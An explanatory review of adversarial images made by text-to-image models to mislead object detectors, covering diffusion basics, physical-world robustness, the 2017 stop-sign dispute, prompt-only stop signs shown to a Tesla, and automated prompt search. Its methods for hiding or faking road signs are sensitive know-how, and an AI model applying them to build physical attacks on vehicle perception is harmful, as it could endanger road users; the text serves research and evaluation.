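# Do adversarial images made by text-to-image models still work in the physical world?

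## How a text prompt becomes a printed image that misleads a detector

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. An object detector takes a picture, draws boxes around the things in it, and gives each box a class, such as "stop sign" or "person", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and surveillance cameras depend on detectors. An adversarial image is one that a detector labels differently from the people who look at it. Text-to-image models are a convenient way to make such images. They can produce a picture in which a detector finds a stop sign and most people do not, or a shirt print whose wearer a detector fails to detect.

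An adversarial image sent to a detector as a file arrives unchanged. If the image is printed and a street camera photographs the print, the printer's colours, the camera's distance and angle, and the lighting all change how it looks, and the adversarial effect may be lost.

### From a prompt to a picture

Nearly all current text-to-image models are diffusion models or closely related to them. In training, software adds random noise to photographs until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to remove it a little at a time. Generating an image uses only the removal process. In the sequence *A-STAR* (2023) describes, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and the program starts from pure random noise. The network then removes some of the noise in each of a fixed number of steps, using the encoded prompt each time, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. The prompt influences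 the image through cross-attention, a calculation that ties each word to regions of the emerging picture. If the prompt mentions a cat and a bird, the word "cat" mainly affects the region where the cat is forming.

Most of these models need the decoder because they denoise a compressed representation of the picture, called the latent, instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, moved the process into the latent, which greatly reduced the computation needed. Google's Imagen works differently. According to *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), one model makes a picture 64 pixels square and two more enlarge it, first to 256 and then to 1,024. The latent gives an attacker something to adjust other than individual pixels.

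Users can also set how strictly the picture follows the words. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans trained a single network both with the condition (here, the prompt) and with a blank in its place. At every step the program computes both predictions of the noise and stretches the difference between them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t \mid y) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

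Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $y$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the blank prompt, $\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $s$ the guidance strength. At $s=0$ the prompt has no influence. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that when $s$ is above 1, the process also moves away from what the network would have drawn without the prompt. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted this method.

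The leading text-to-image models now use transformers and flow matching, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). In flow matching, training mixes a picture with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction that leads from one to the other; *NanoFLUX* (2026) gives the details. The user still types a prompt, and the model still produces a picture from the prompt and random noise. Because new noise gives a new picture, anyone can generate hundreds of candidates from one prompt and keep those that mislead the detector.

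### From a picture to boxes and scores

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, while a detector must also locate the objects in it, which it does by evaluating many boxes at once. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of YOLO v2, a fast detector used in many of these experiments. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for the probability that it contains any object, and 80 for the probabilities of the 80 classes. The software multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability and drops every box whose product is below a confidence threshold. It then deletes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one.

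YOLO does this in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, the other detector that comes up often, works in two stages. One network proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second labels each region and corrects its outline.

Results depend on the chosen threshold. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) altered a printed stop sign so that Faster R-CNN would report a person, then photographed it from 15 positions. With a threshold of 0.3, "person" was the top detection in 13 of the 15 photographs, or 87%. Based on the scores they list, that would fall to 9, or 60%, at 0.5, the default of the software they used. A higher threshold would, however, make it easier to hide an object from the detector.

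An attacker may want a detector to make either of two errors. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, call them the hiding attack, in which the detector misses an object that is there, and the appearing attack, in which it reports an object of the attacker's choice where there is none. Eykholt and colleagues use the terms "disappearance" and "creation". Chen and colleagues' sign partly does both, since it makes the detector miss a stop sign and report a person.

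Hiding a stop sign from YOLO v2 means keeping the stop-sign score low in all 1,805 boxes, so Eykholt and colleagues reduce the highest such score in the image. An appearing attack needs only one box above the threshold. Distance helps hiding attacks but not appearing attacks, because detectors miss small, faraway objects even without an attack. A miss at long range therefore means little unless the detector finds an unaltered object from the same spot.

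### Three ways of making the image

Text-to-image models enter these attacks in three ways, which differ mostly in how much the attacker must know about the detector.

The simplest method uses only a prompt. Someone asks the generator for an object but changes one or more of the features people recognise it by (its shape, colour, text or pattern), as in "blue stop sign", and prints the result. No detector is needed, except perhaps to pick out the images that work. In experiments on stop signs, a prompt alone has been enough to mislead a detector.

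Prompt plus optimisation uses a detector to guide image generation. The generator still starts from a text prompt, but as the image forms, software passes it to a detector, calculates how small changes to the latent would alter the detector's score, and makes the changes that help mislead it. The attacker needs the weights of the target detector, or of a surrogate similar enough for the attack to transfer.

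Optimisation with a reference image starts from an existing picture, such as a shirt design. Inversion finds the latent from which the generator would reproduce that picture. The optimiser then changes the latent, and the generator renders a new image from it. Ideally, the new image still looks like the original design.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, sort the field more finely, into six roles for diffusion models. Of the fifty papers they catalogue, four use generated images to attack object detectors. All four alter the latent rather than relying on the prompt alone, and three assume full access to the detector's weights. So when an image from this literature still misleads a detector after printing, the effect may come from the optimiser rather than the generator. Images made from a prompt alone are a cleaner test of what the generator contributes.

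### Between the file and the camera

Several things happen to a picture on its way from a file to a detector's input.

- Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen shows, and they shift some of those they can. Eykholt and colleagues photographed a print of a digital image to show the difference. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found large colour errors in commercial 3D printing, and the errors varied from one print to the next.
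- The picture shrinks with distance, until each camera pixel covers a patch of the print and records roughly its average.
- Seen from the side, the print looks narrower, and its far edge looks shorter than its near edge.
- Light changes brightness and contrast. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, photographed an altered stop sign from 45 positions. It misled Faster R-CNN in 80% of them outdoors but only 58% in a dimmer room, where the camera, they suggest, failed to pick up the faint changes. A version they had adapted to dim conditions did better indoors (73%) than out (60%).
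- Lenses blur and sensors add noise. Xue and colleagues imitate the loss of sharpness with distance by blurring a picture more the smaller it gets.
- The background changes too, and detectors use it. Zhao and colleagues found it worthwhile to paste the object into scenes where such an object normally occurs while they were building an attack.

Size and angle are easy to put into numbers with a pinhole camera, the simplest model of how a lens forms an image. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers $w = fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. Take $f = 2{,}000$ and a poster 60 cm wide:

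| Distance | Facing the camera | Turned by 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 240 pixels | about 120 pixels |
| 10 m | 120 pixels | about 60 pixels |
| 20 m | 60 pixels | about 30 pixels |
| 30 m | 40 pixels | about 20 pixels |

Turning the poster skews the pattern slightly as well as squeezing it. At 5 m, the nearer half covers about 63 pixels and the farther half about 57.

Suppose the generated file was 1,024 pixels wide. Each camera pixel then blends about 18 pixels of the file at 5 m and about 650 at 30 m. A detail one centimetre across on the poster spans four camera pixels at 5 m but only two-thirds of a pixel at 30 m, so it is lost. Many detectors then shrink the frame further. An early version of YOLO worked on images 448 pixels wide, so if the camera's frame is 1,920 pixels across, the poster at 30 m ends up about 9 pixels wide. Large areas of colour and a bold outline can survive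 at that size, but fine texture is lost.

### Expectation over transformation

The classic way to make an adversarial image is to change every pixel by a tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the score of the wrong class. No single change is visible, but the changes add up inside the network. The pattern fits one exact grid of pixels. When the image is photographed from slightly further back, each camera pixel mixes several of the original ones, and the changes partly cancel.

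Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to optimise for many views at once. They look for an altered image $x'$ that scores well on average over a whole distribution $T$ of simulated changes:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $t$ is a random combination of transformations, such as a rotation with some dimming and noise, and $P(y \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's class $y$ after those transformations. The second term measures how far the altered image departs from the original $x$ in the same simulated view, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. At each step, the software draws a new batch of transformations, computes a change to the image that improves the objective on average across the batch, and applies it. To adapt this method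 to Faster R-CNN, Chen and colleagues also average over all the regions the detector proposes.

The gain was large. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class. Across 1,000 simulated views of each photograph, the classifier reported the chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from all around it, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle and 2 as a turtle. A printed baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

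With this method, the alteration has to be more visible to work across a wider range of conditions, and it isn't guaranteed to work outside the simulated range. In the turtle simulation, the camera distance varied by only a factor of 1.2, whereas a car approaching the poster in the table from 30 m to 5 m covers a factor of six. Chen and colleagues had not simulated the distortion caused by a slanted view, and at 60 degrees Faster R-CNN recognised all three of their most heavily altered signs as stop signs.

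Prompting alone doesn't optimize an image's individual pixels, so the image might still mislead a detector once printed, even without this treatment. Only a test with a printed copy can show whether it does.

### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that many still misled a classifier. But the camera faced the page almost straight on. An argument that ran through the second half of 2017 made clear how much the camera's distance and angle matter.

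*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) tested printed attacks at two camera distances. The researchers altered photographs of stop signs to hide them from YOLO, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which for such small signs stands in for several metres on a road. With the attack that was strongest at 0.5 m, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at that distance. At 1.5 m it found 27% and 28%, so the effect had vanished, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might prove a curiosity. The 1.5 m result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left few for the attack to hide. One coarser pattern, made against a classifier, hid signs from YOLO better at 1.5 m than at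 0.5 m, which suggests that a pattern works best at a particular distance, not necessarily the shortest.

Replies came the same month, including Athalye and colleagues' paper with the turtle. In another, Evtimov and colleagues covered stop signs with posters and stickers that misled a sign classifier from many positions. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, then ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the Evtimov team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues attributed the difference to the Evtimov team's preprocessing, which cropped each photograph to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before classification. That step removes most of the effect of distance and angle, and no detector places its boxes that precisely. They wrote of patterns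 that could fool a detector under changing views, "There is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

By December, both camps had published evidence. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported stickers that kept YOLO from detecting a real stop sign until the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. Three of the four sceptics published their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their pattern, optimised over frames from many videos, worked when inserted digitally but not when printed. When software pasted it into such videos, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames. When they printed the same pattern, stuck it on a real sign and drove past, the detector found the sign in 121 of 185 frames (65%), no less often than the ordinary sign nearby (58%).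 Only a much more garish pattern clearly reduced detection in print, to 37% of frames against 74% for the ordinary sign.

By 2018, researchers knew that detectors could be misled physically and were testing at what range. Chen and colleagues drove towards an altered stop sign with a genuine one beside it as a control. Faster R-CNN recognised the genuine sign in all 405 frames and the altered one in only one. The attack transferred poorly to other detectors. When shown 15 photographs of another of the altered signs, six of seven other detectors recognised it as a stop sign in all of them. Eykholt and colleagues' poster hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of video frames in a laboratory and 72.5% outdoors, at up to 30 feet. Against Faster R-CNN, which was not used to make the poster, it worked in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 25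 m and to angles of 60 degrees on either side. They found that a single pattern was not enough for their appearing attacks, so they nested one made for short range inside another made for long range.

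## Stop signs with their recognition cues removed by prompt

Research on adversarial images made by prompt alone began with stop signs that lacked the features people use to recognise them. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, asked text-to-image models for such signs and found that object detectors often still reported a stop sign. They named this the natural denoising diffusion attack, "natural" because nobody adjusts the image to fool a detector. They also asked 82 people what they saw in the images, tested two explanations for the detections, and showed printed copies to a Tesla.

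### The prompts and the images

Based on earlier work on human vision, the team held that people recognise objects mainly by shape, texture and colour. They split texture into text and pattern, because people may not accept a sign without the word STOP as a stop sign. They then wrote a prompt template for each of the four cues. Every template keeps the object's name. The shape and colour templates put a wrong shape or colour before the name, as in "blue stop sign", while the text and pattern templates ask for different lettering or a painted pattern after it. The team calls the cues "robust features", but "robust" here does not mean that they survive printing.

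Keeping or altering each of four cues gives 16 combinations. For each combination, the team generated 50 stop-sign images with each of three models: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF. They did the same for fire hydrants and horses, without the text cue. They chose these three objects because, in a preliminary trial, detectors recognised generated versions of them more often than those of other objects, so the rates below are probably higher than for a typical object. By publication, the public dataset had grown to 45,820 images of 15 kinds of object, from seven generators.

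A cue counts as removed in this study if the prompt asked for its removal, but a generator may ignore part of a prompt and draw an ordinary red octagon. Sato and colleagues report that their generators followed prompts very faithfully, but they could not afford to have people check every image.

### What the detectors reported

The team ran five detectors on the images: YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR and RTMDet. All five were trained on COCO, a large public collection of photographs with labelled objects. An image counted as detected if the detector found at least one stop sign in it with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The table gives the average detection rate across the five detectors and the share of answers in which people said they saw a stop sign in DeepFloyd IF's images.

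| Cue altered | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | People (DeepFloyd IF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

The detectors still found a stop sign in most images with one cue altered, except when Stable Diffusion 2 changed the shape. Changing the shape reduced detection most for Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, while changing the pattern reduced it most for DALL-E 2. Since the detectors were the same throughout, the generators probably carried out the same instruction differently. For example, one might add a pattern to the whole sign and another to only part of it.

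With all four cues altered, the rates fell sharply. The paper's introduction cites 32%, which is the rate for DeepFloyd IF, the most effective of the three generators. The average across all three is 22%. The rates also varied by detector. YOLOv3 found a stop sign in 60% of DeepFloyd IF's fully altered images. YOLOv5 found none in the fully altered images from DeepFloyd IF or DALL-E 2, and found one in only 6% of those from Stable Diffusion 2. YOLOv8, though newer than YOLOv5, was generally easier to mislead, especially with images from DALL-E 2.

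Four image classifiers did worse than the detectors. On average, they labelled between 47% and 78% of the fully altered images as stop signs, depending on the generator. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier has to assign every image to one of its classes, while a detector can leave an object unlabelled. COCO has no class for any other road sign, so "stop sign" may be the nearest label for a strange sign.

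These rates all come from giving image files directly to a model. Later tests have been less favourable. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 15.3% success rate for the method, and *MAGIC* (2024) re-tested the released stop-sign images after pasting them into scenes.

A separate team repeated the method on a small scale. In *A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks*, Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2024) used Adobe Firefly to make 160 altered versions of four German road signs. They kept only images that one classifier, ResNeXt, took for a traffic sign with over 80% confidence, so their results don't show how often the method succeeds. Two other classifiers, MobileNet and VGG16, each recognised more than 90% of genuine signs, but MobileNet took about 81%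 of the selected images for real signs and VGG16 only about 29%, so an image that misleads one model may have little effect on another.

### The comparison with an older generator

Sato and colleagues also tested BigSleep to find out whether diffusion models are special in this respect. BigSleep combines BigGAN, an older type of image generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN), with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. It repeatedly adjusts BigGAN's input until the picture scores highly against the prompt. They report a 7.5% detection rate for BigSleep's stop signs, compared with at least 28% for Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF with all four cues altered. They suggest that diffusion models, being better at generating images, may also add more patterns that only a neural network picks up.

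A simpler explanation is that BigSleep was bad at drawing stop signs. People saw a stop sign in only 4% of the images it made from the plain prompt, compared with 56% for DeepFloyd IF, and a detector is unlikely to find a stop sign in a picture that doesn't show one. DALL-E 2 doesn't fit the pattern well either, since its rate with all four cues altered was 6%, no better than BigSleep's 7.5%.

The team found that detection rates may also be linked to how accurately a generator writes text. They asked each of the four generators for pictures of five words, 20 pictures per word, and used text-recognition software to compare the results with the words requested. DeepFloyd IF wrote most accurately, followed by DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and BigSleep, and average detection rates followed the same order. But four generators are too few to establish a correlation, and DALL-E 2 drops below Stable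 Diffusion 2 in detection rate if only the fully altered images are counted. The researchers propose measuring writing accuracy only as a rough check on a generator. They also propose a simple defence that looks for the word "stop" on the sign.

### "88% detected, 93% not noticed"

In the study's best-known result, detectors found 88% of stop signs with altered text, and 93% of people did not see such signs as stop signs. The two figures come from different sets of DeepFloyd IF images.

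The 88% is an average over five detectors and all 50 images with altered text. The 93% comes from a survey of 82 English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They answered yes or no to whether each picture contained a stop sign. They saw three real photographs first, then three images for each DeepFloyd IF prompt, then three for each BigSleep prompt. For altered text, 7% of the answers were "yes" and 93% were "no".

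If both rates held for the same images, a random choice of image, detector and person would give the desired result (the detector sees a stop sign, the person doesn't) at least 81% of the time. But the human rate comes from three images, which may not be typical of the 50. The team had also chosen the study images from those that fooled at least one detector. This matters little for altered text, because Faster R-CNN alone detected 96% of the images, but it matters more for the fully altered signs, many of which fooled no detector or only one or two. If this selection had any effect, it probably raised the human recognition rate, because images that look more like stop signs are more likely to fool a detector.

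The participants also recognised only 65% of the real stop signs. Careless answers or difficult photographs could explain this, and either would add "no" answers unrelated to the altered text. The plain DeepFloyd IF signs are a better baseline. Participants recognised 56% of those, and changing the text lowered this to 7%, which is still a large effect.

"Not noticed" is also a poor description of what the study measured. Someone who answers "no" to a red octagon with the wrong word on it has noticed the sign and decided that it isn't a stop sign. A driver would probably see it and perhaps find it odd. The study shows only that people would seldom mistake it for a real stop sign.

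Detections of signs with only the text altered are the easiest to explain. The prompt leaves the shape, colour and pattern alone, so a detector that reports a stop sign may be relying on the same red octagon that people see. The lettering on a real sign is also unreadable at a distance. The fully altered signs are better evidence that detectors respond to something other than the cues people use. Detectors identified 32% of these as stop signs, while people recognised 8%.

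Fire hydrants and horses, which have no lettering to change, also divided people and detectors. These figures are for DeepFloyd IF:

| Cue altered | Fire hydrant, detectors | Fire hydrant, people | Horse, detectors | Horse, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 57% | 88% | 59% |
| Shape | 52% | 1% | 90% | 7% |
| Colour | 88% | 31% | 68% | 14% |
| Pattern | 88% | 48% | 52% | 2% |
| All three | 47% | 2% | 26% | 7% |

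Changing a horse's shape barely affected the detectors, but people mostly stopped seeing a horse. For fire hydrants, shape was the most important cue for both people and detectors. The results for people again come from three images per prompt, but the gaps on all three objects are wide enough to make it fairly clear that people and detectors weigh the cues differently, though it is harder to establish what the detectors use instead.

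### Non-robust features

Sato and colleagues think the answer is non-robust features, an idea from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A classifier learns to use anything in its training pictures that helps predict the label. Some of these features, such as a faint texture that is more common in pictures of one class, mean nothing to people and are easy to change without anyone noticing.

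The formal definition covers a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an opponent has made the most harmful change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, for instance all changes too small to see:

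$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features carry real information. They took small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 set and altered each one very slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It could have learned to do this only from the slight alterations.

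This would explain why a single generated image can mislead several detectors that nobody used to make it. Models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar non-robust features, and a generator trained on such pictures might reproduce those features whenever the prompt includes the object's name.

Non-robust features can be destroyed by a tiny worst-case change, but they may survive printing because printer and camera errors aren't chosen to do the most harm. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. The researchers made two kinds of adversarial image from CIFAR-10 pictures, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Images from a standard attack, which mostly exploits features that separately trained models share, kept the attacker's label in 95.1% of cases. Images designed not to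 transfer to other models kept it in only 3.9%. So shared non-robust features can survive mild random changes, though the changes tested were much milder than a change in distance from 5 m to 30 m.

The stop-sign experiment also doesn't fully match this theory. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it withstands small changes, whereas Sato and colleagues chose their four cues because people use them. A generated sign can lose all four cues and still have visible features that withstand small changes, such as a post, a white border or a street behind it. Zhao and colleagues had already found the background useful in building their attacks. A detector that finds a stop sign in such a picture may therefore be responding only to visible features.

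### Two tests of the cause

To test the explanation directly, Sato and colleagues trained one classifier normally and another on "robustified" pictures, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues. The method requires a model that has already had adversarial training, in which software repeatedly attacks the model as it learns. For each training picture, the software takes an unrelated picture and changes its pixels until the model's internal representations of the two pictures match. The altered picture keeps the features the robust model uses, but its other features no longer predict the label. An ordinary classifier trained on such pictures should depend less on non-robust features.

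The researchers trained both classifiers on objects cropped from COCO photographs, using 500 per class. Both correctly classified 93% of plain generated stop signs. When the prompts altered all four cues, the normal classifier still labelled 78% as stop signs and the robustified one 61%. The researchers concluded that non-robust features play an important part in the effect.

The averages conceal large differences between generators:

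| Images with all cues altered | Normal classifier | Robustified classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, DALL-E 2 | 70% | 34% |
| Stop sign, Stable Diffusion 2 | 66% | 58% |
| Stop sign, DeepFloyd IF | 98% | 92% |
| Fire hydrant, DALL-E 2 | 36% | 10% |
| Fire hydrant, Stable Diffusion 2 | 38% | 42% |
| Fire hydrant, DeepFloyd IF | 90% | 20% |

Most of the difference for stop signs comes from DALL-E 2, whose fully altered signs fooled detectors least. With DeepFloyd IF, whose signs fooled them most, the robustified classifier still classified 92% of the images as stop signs. Taken at face value, this means that non-robust features were not needed to recognize a stop sign in nearly every image.

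The results differ for fire hydrants. DeepFloyd IF shows by far the largest gap, which supports the explanation, and Stable Diffusion 2 shows none. DALL-E 2's gap is less informative than it appears, because the robustified classifier also did much worse than the other classifier on DALL-E 2's plain fire hydrants (66% against 94%). Both classifiers lost a little under 60 percentage points relative to plain images.

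The test failed for horses because the robustified classifier recognised only 26% of the plain generated horses, against 69% for the normal one, so a low score on altered horses was uninformative. The researchers found that the horses in the robustified training pictures no longer looked like horses. Sato and colleagues note that Ilyas and colleagues developed the method on CIFAR-10, and that it may not suit pictures from COCO.

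The work of Crawford and colleagues raises a more general problem with the method. They repeated the robustified training on CIFAR-10 and attacked the resulting classifier by changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, whereas an adversarially trained model kept 61.6%. Further analysis indicated that the robustified classifier had returned to using non-robust features. If the same happened with the stop signs, the 92% for DeepFloyd IF could be partly due to those features, so the test can't establish how much they contribute.

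The other test concerned training data. The detectors were trained on COCO pictures, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 may have been too. A generator might then reproduce accidental details of those pictures, and a detector might recognise them. To check, Sato and colleagues randomly split each of three sets of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, into two halves. They trained a diffusion model and a classifier on each half, generated 100 images per class, and had both classifiers label them.

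Classifiers scored similarly whether or not they had learned from the same half of the training pictures as the generator. On MNIST, every combination scored 100%. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10, where the classifier from the same half scored 71% on one generator's images and the other classifier scored 64%. Both classifiers scored 67% on the second generator's images. A classifier can therefore recognise generated images without having learned from the same individual pictures as the generator.

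That conclusion is narrower than the paper's, which attributes the attack to non-robust features instead of shared data. The test used ordinary images with no cues altered, so the classifiers could recognise them by visible features. Two random halves of one collection also have the same statistical regularities. Ilyas and colleagues expect models trained on separate samples of the same kind of picture to learn similar non-robust features, so the result is what we would expect if similar data caused the effect. Testing that possibility would require training the generator on one kind of picture and the classifier on another.

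Neither test includes altered signs made without a generator, such as a real sign repainted blue or an artist's drawing. If detectors responded to those as often as to the generated ones, the generator would add only convenience. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish the cause.

### Eleven prints and a Tesla

For the physical test, Sato and colleagues printed 11 images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of the 11 prints (73%) succeeded, meaning that a stop sign appeared on the car's display. This is notable because nobody had optimised the images against the Tesla or used expectation over transformation to prepare them for printing. But the sample is very small, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

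The team chose the 11 images using detectors' confidence scores on the image files, particularly the scores from YOLOv5, the hardest of the five detectors to fool. An attacker could do the same, so 73% is a reasonable first estimate of the success rate for carefully selected images. It does not estimate the rate for randomly chosen generated images.

The prints also do not correspond closely to the images in the earlier experiments. According to the supplement by Sato and colleagues, three of the eight successful prints came from Stable Diffusion 2, two from Google Duet, two from Adobe Firefly and one from DALL-E. Most of those from Firefly and Stable Diffusion 2 needed more carefully worded prompts than the dataset's templates. The two from Google Duet needed no altered cues, because the plain prompt produced pictures that the researchers judged not to look like stop signs. DeepFloyd IF,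 the most effective generator in the digital tests, supplied only one print, and it failed. DeepFloyd IF was also the only diffusion model used in the study of 82 people, so that study provides no data on how people would see any of the eight prints that worked.

Sato and colleagues argue that the result can't be a coincidence, because the Tesla detected stop signs in prints that were blue, purple or green, or had the wrong shape. Those differences do make a chance resemblance to a red octagon unlikely. But the researchers don't report testing equally odd signs painted by hand, which the car might also have accepted.

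The paper gives no distances, angles or light levels for the test. On range, the researchers say only that the attacks "were not as robust at different distances", without giving figures, and conclude from this that there may be no immediate threat to a fast-moving car. The test therefore shows that the effect can survive printing and a car's own camera under some conditions, but the range of those conditions is unknown.

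A car's memory partly determines how much the loss at other distances matters. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, tested this memory in four commercial cars. The researchers showed the cars real signs for as little as one second, hid the signs for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory. An appearing attack on such a car has to work only once during the approach. If a print always misleads the car over one half of the approach and never over the other, its success rate averaged over distance is 50%, but the car displays the false sign every time. However, only two of the four cars could recognize stop signs, and one of those two had no such memory. The researchers did not disclose which car was which, so it is unclear whether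 a brief false detection would be enough on a Tesla.

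## Searching for prompts whose images are misclassified

Sato and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and then checked which images misled a detector. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used software to search for the words. The target was an animal classifier, and an image succeeded if the classifier gave any label other than the animal in the prompt. The search changes only the prompt, not the pixels or the latent, so an attacker can run it on a commercial generator such as Midjourney without access to its weights.

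### Why single changes are not enough

An earlier project shows why prompts have to be searched for. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) looked for kinds of picture that a classifier often gets wrong, in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once, with 16 Stable Diffusion images for each.

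One classifier still recognised a minivan when the prompt changed only its colour, size or surroundings. When the minivan was small and orange, stood in a snowy forest and faced away from the viewer, it misclassified 300 of 1,000 images as snowploughs. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this happened because snowploughs are more often orange and photographed in snow than minivans are, and because a rear view doesn't show that the minivan has no plough.

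They fix the list of combinations before testing, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the results of each round to choose the next prompts.

### How the search works

Each prompt names the animal and has slots for other details, including number, colour, posture, weather and appearance (clothing, for instance). A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates found so far, fills the slots:

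1. The program starts with a group of prompts whose slots hold different words.
2. The generator draws images from each prompt, and the classifier labels them.
3. The program scores each prompt by how often its images mislead the classifier and how well they still match the animal.
4. It builds new prompts by mixing words from high-scoring ones, and now and then swaps in a random word.
5. It shortens the list of available words as the search goes on, then returns to step 2.

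Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, who reran the search with a newer generator, write the two parts of the score as

$$\text{ASR}(p) = \frac{\#\{f(G(p)) \ne y\}}{\#\{G(p)\}}, \qquad \text{SEM}(p) = \text{CLIP}\big(G(p),\, g_t\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $G(p)$ the images made from it, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct animal and $g_t$ a plain description of that animal. The first part is the share of images that $f$ mislabels. The second is CLIP's measure of how well the images match $g_t$.

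The attacker needs only the classifier's label for each image, not its weights, but must query it many times. Shortening the word list reduced the number of queries from 201 to 127. If each query is one image, that saves about $9 per search at the $0.12 per image that Zhu and colleagues quote for DALL-E 3.

### Which words mislead the classifier

The table shows the share of generated images that the classifiers mislabelled, averaged over ten animals. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Animals-10 is a smaller collection covering these ten animals.

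| How the words were chosen | Classifiers trained on ImageNet | Classifiers adapted to Animals-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 84.7% | 85.7% |

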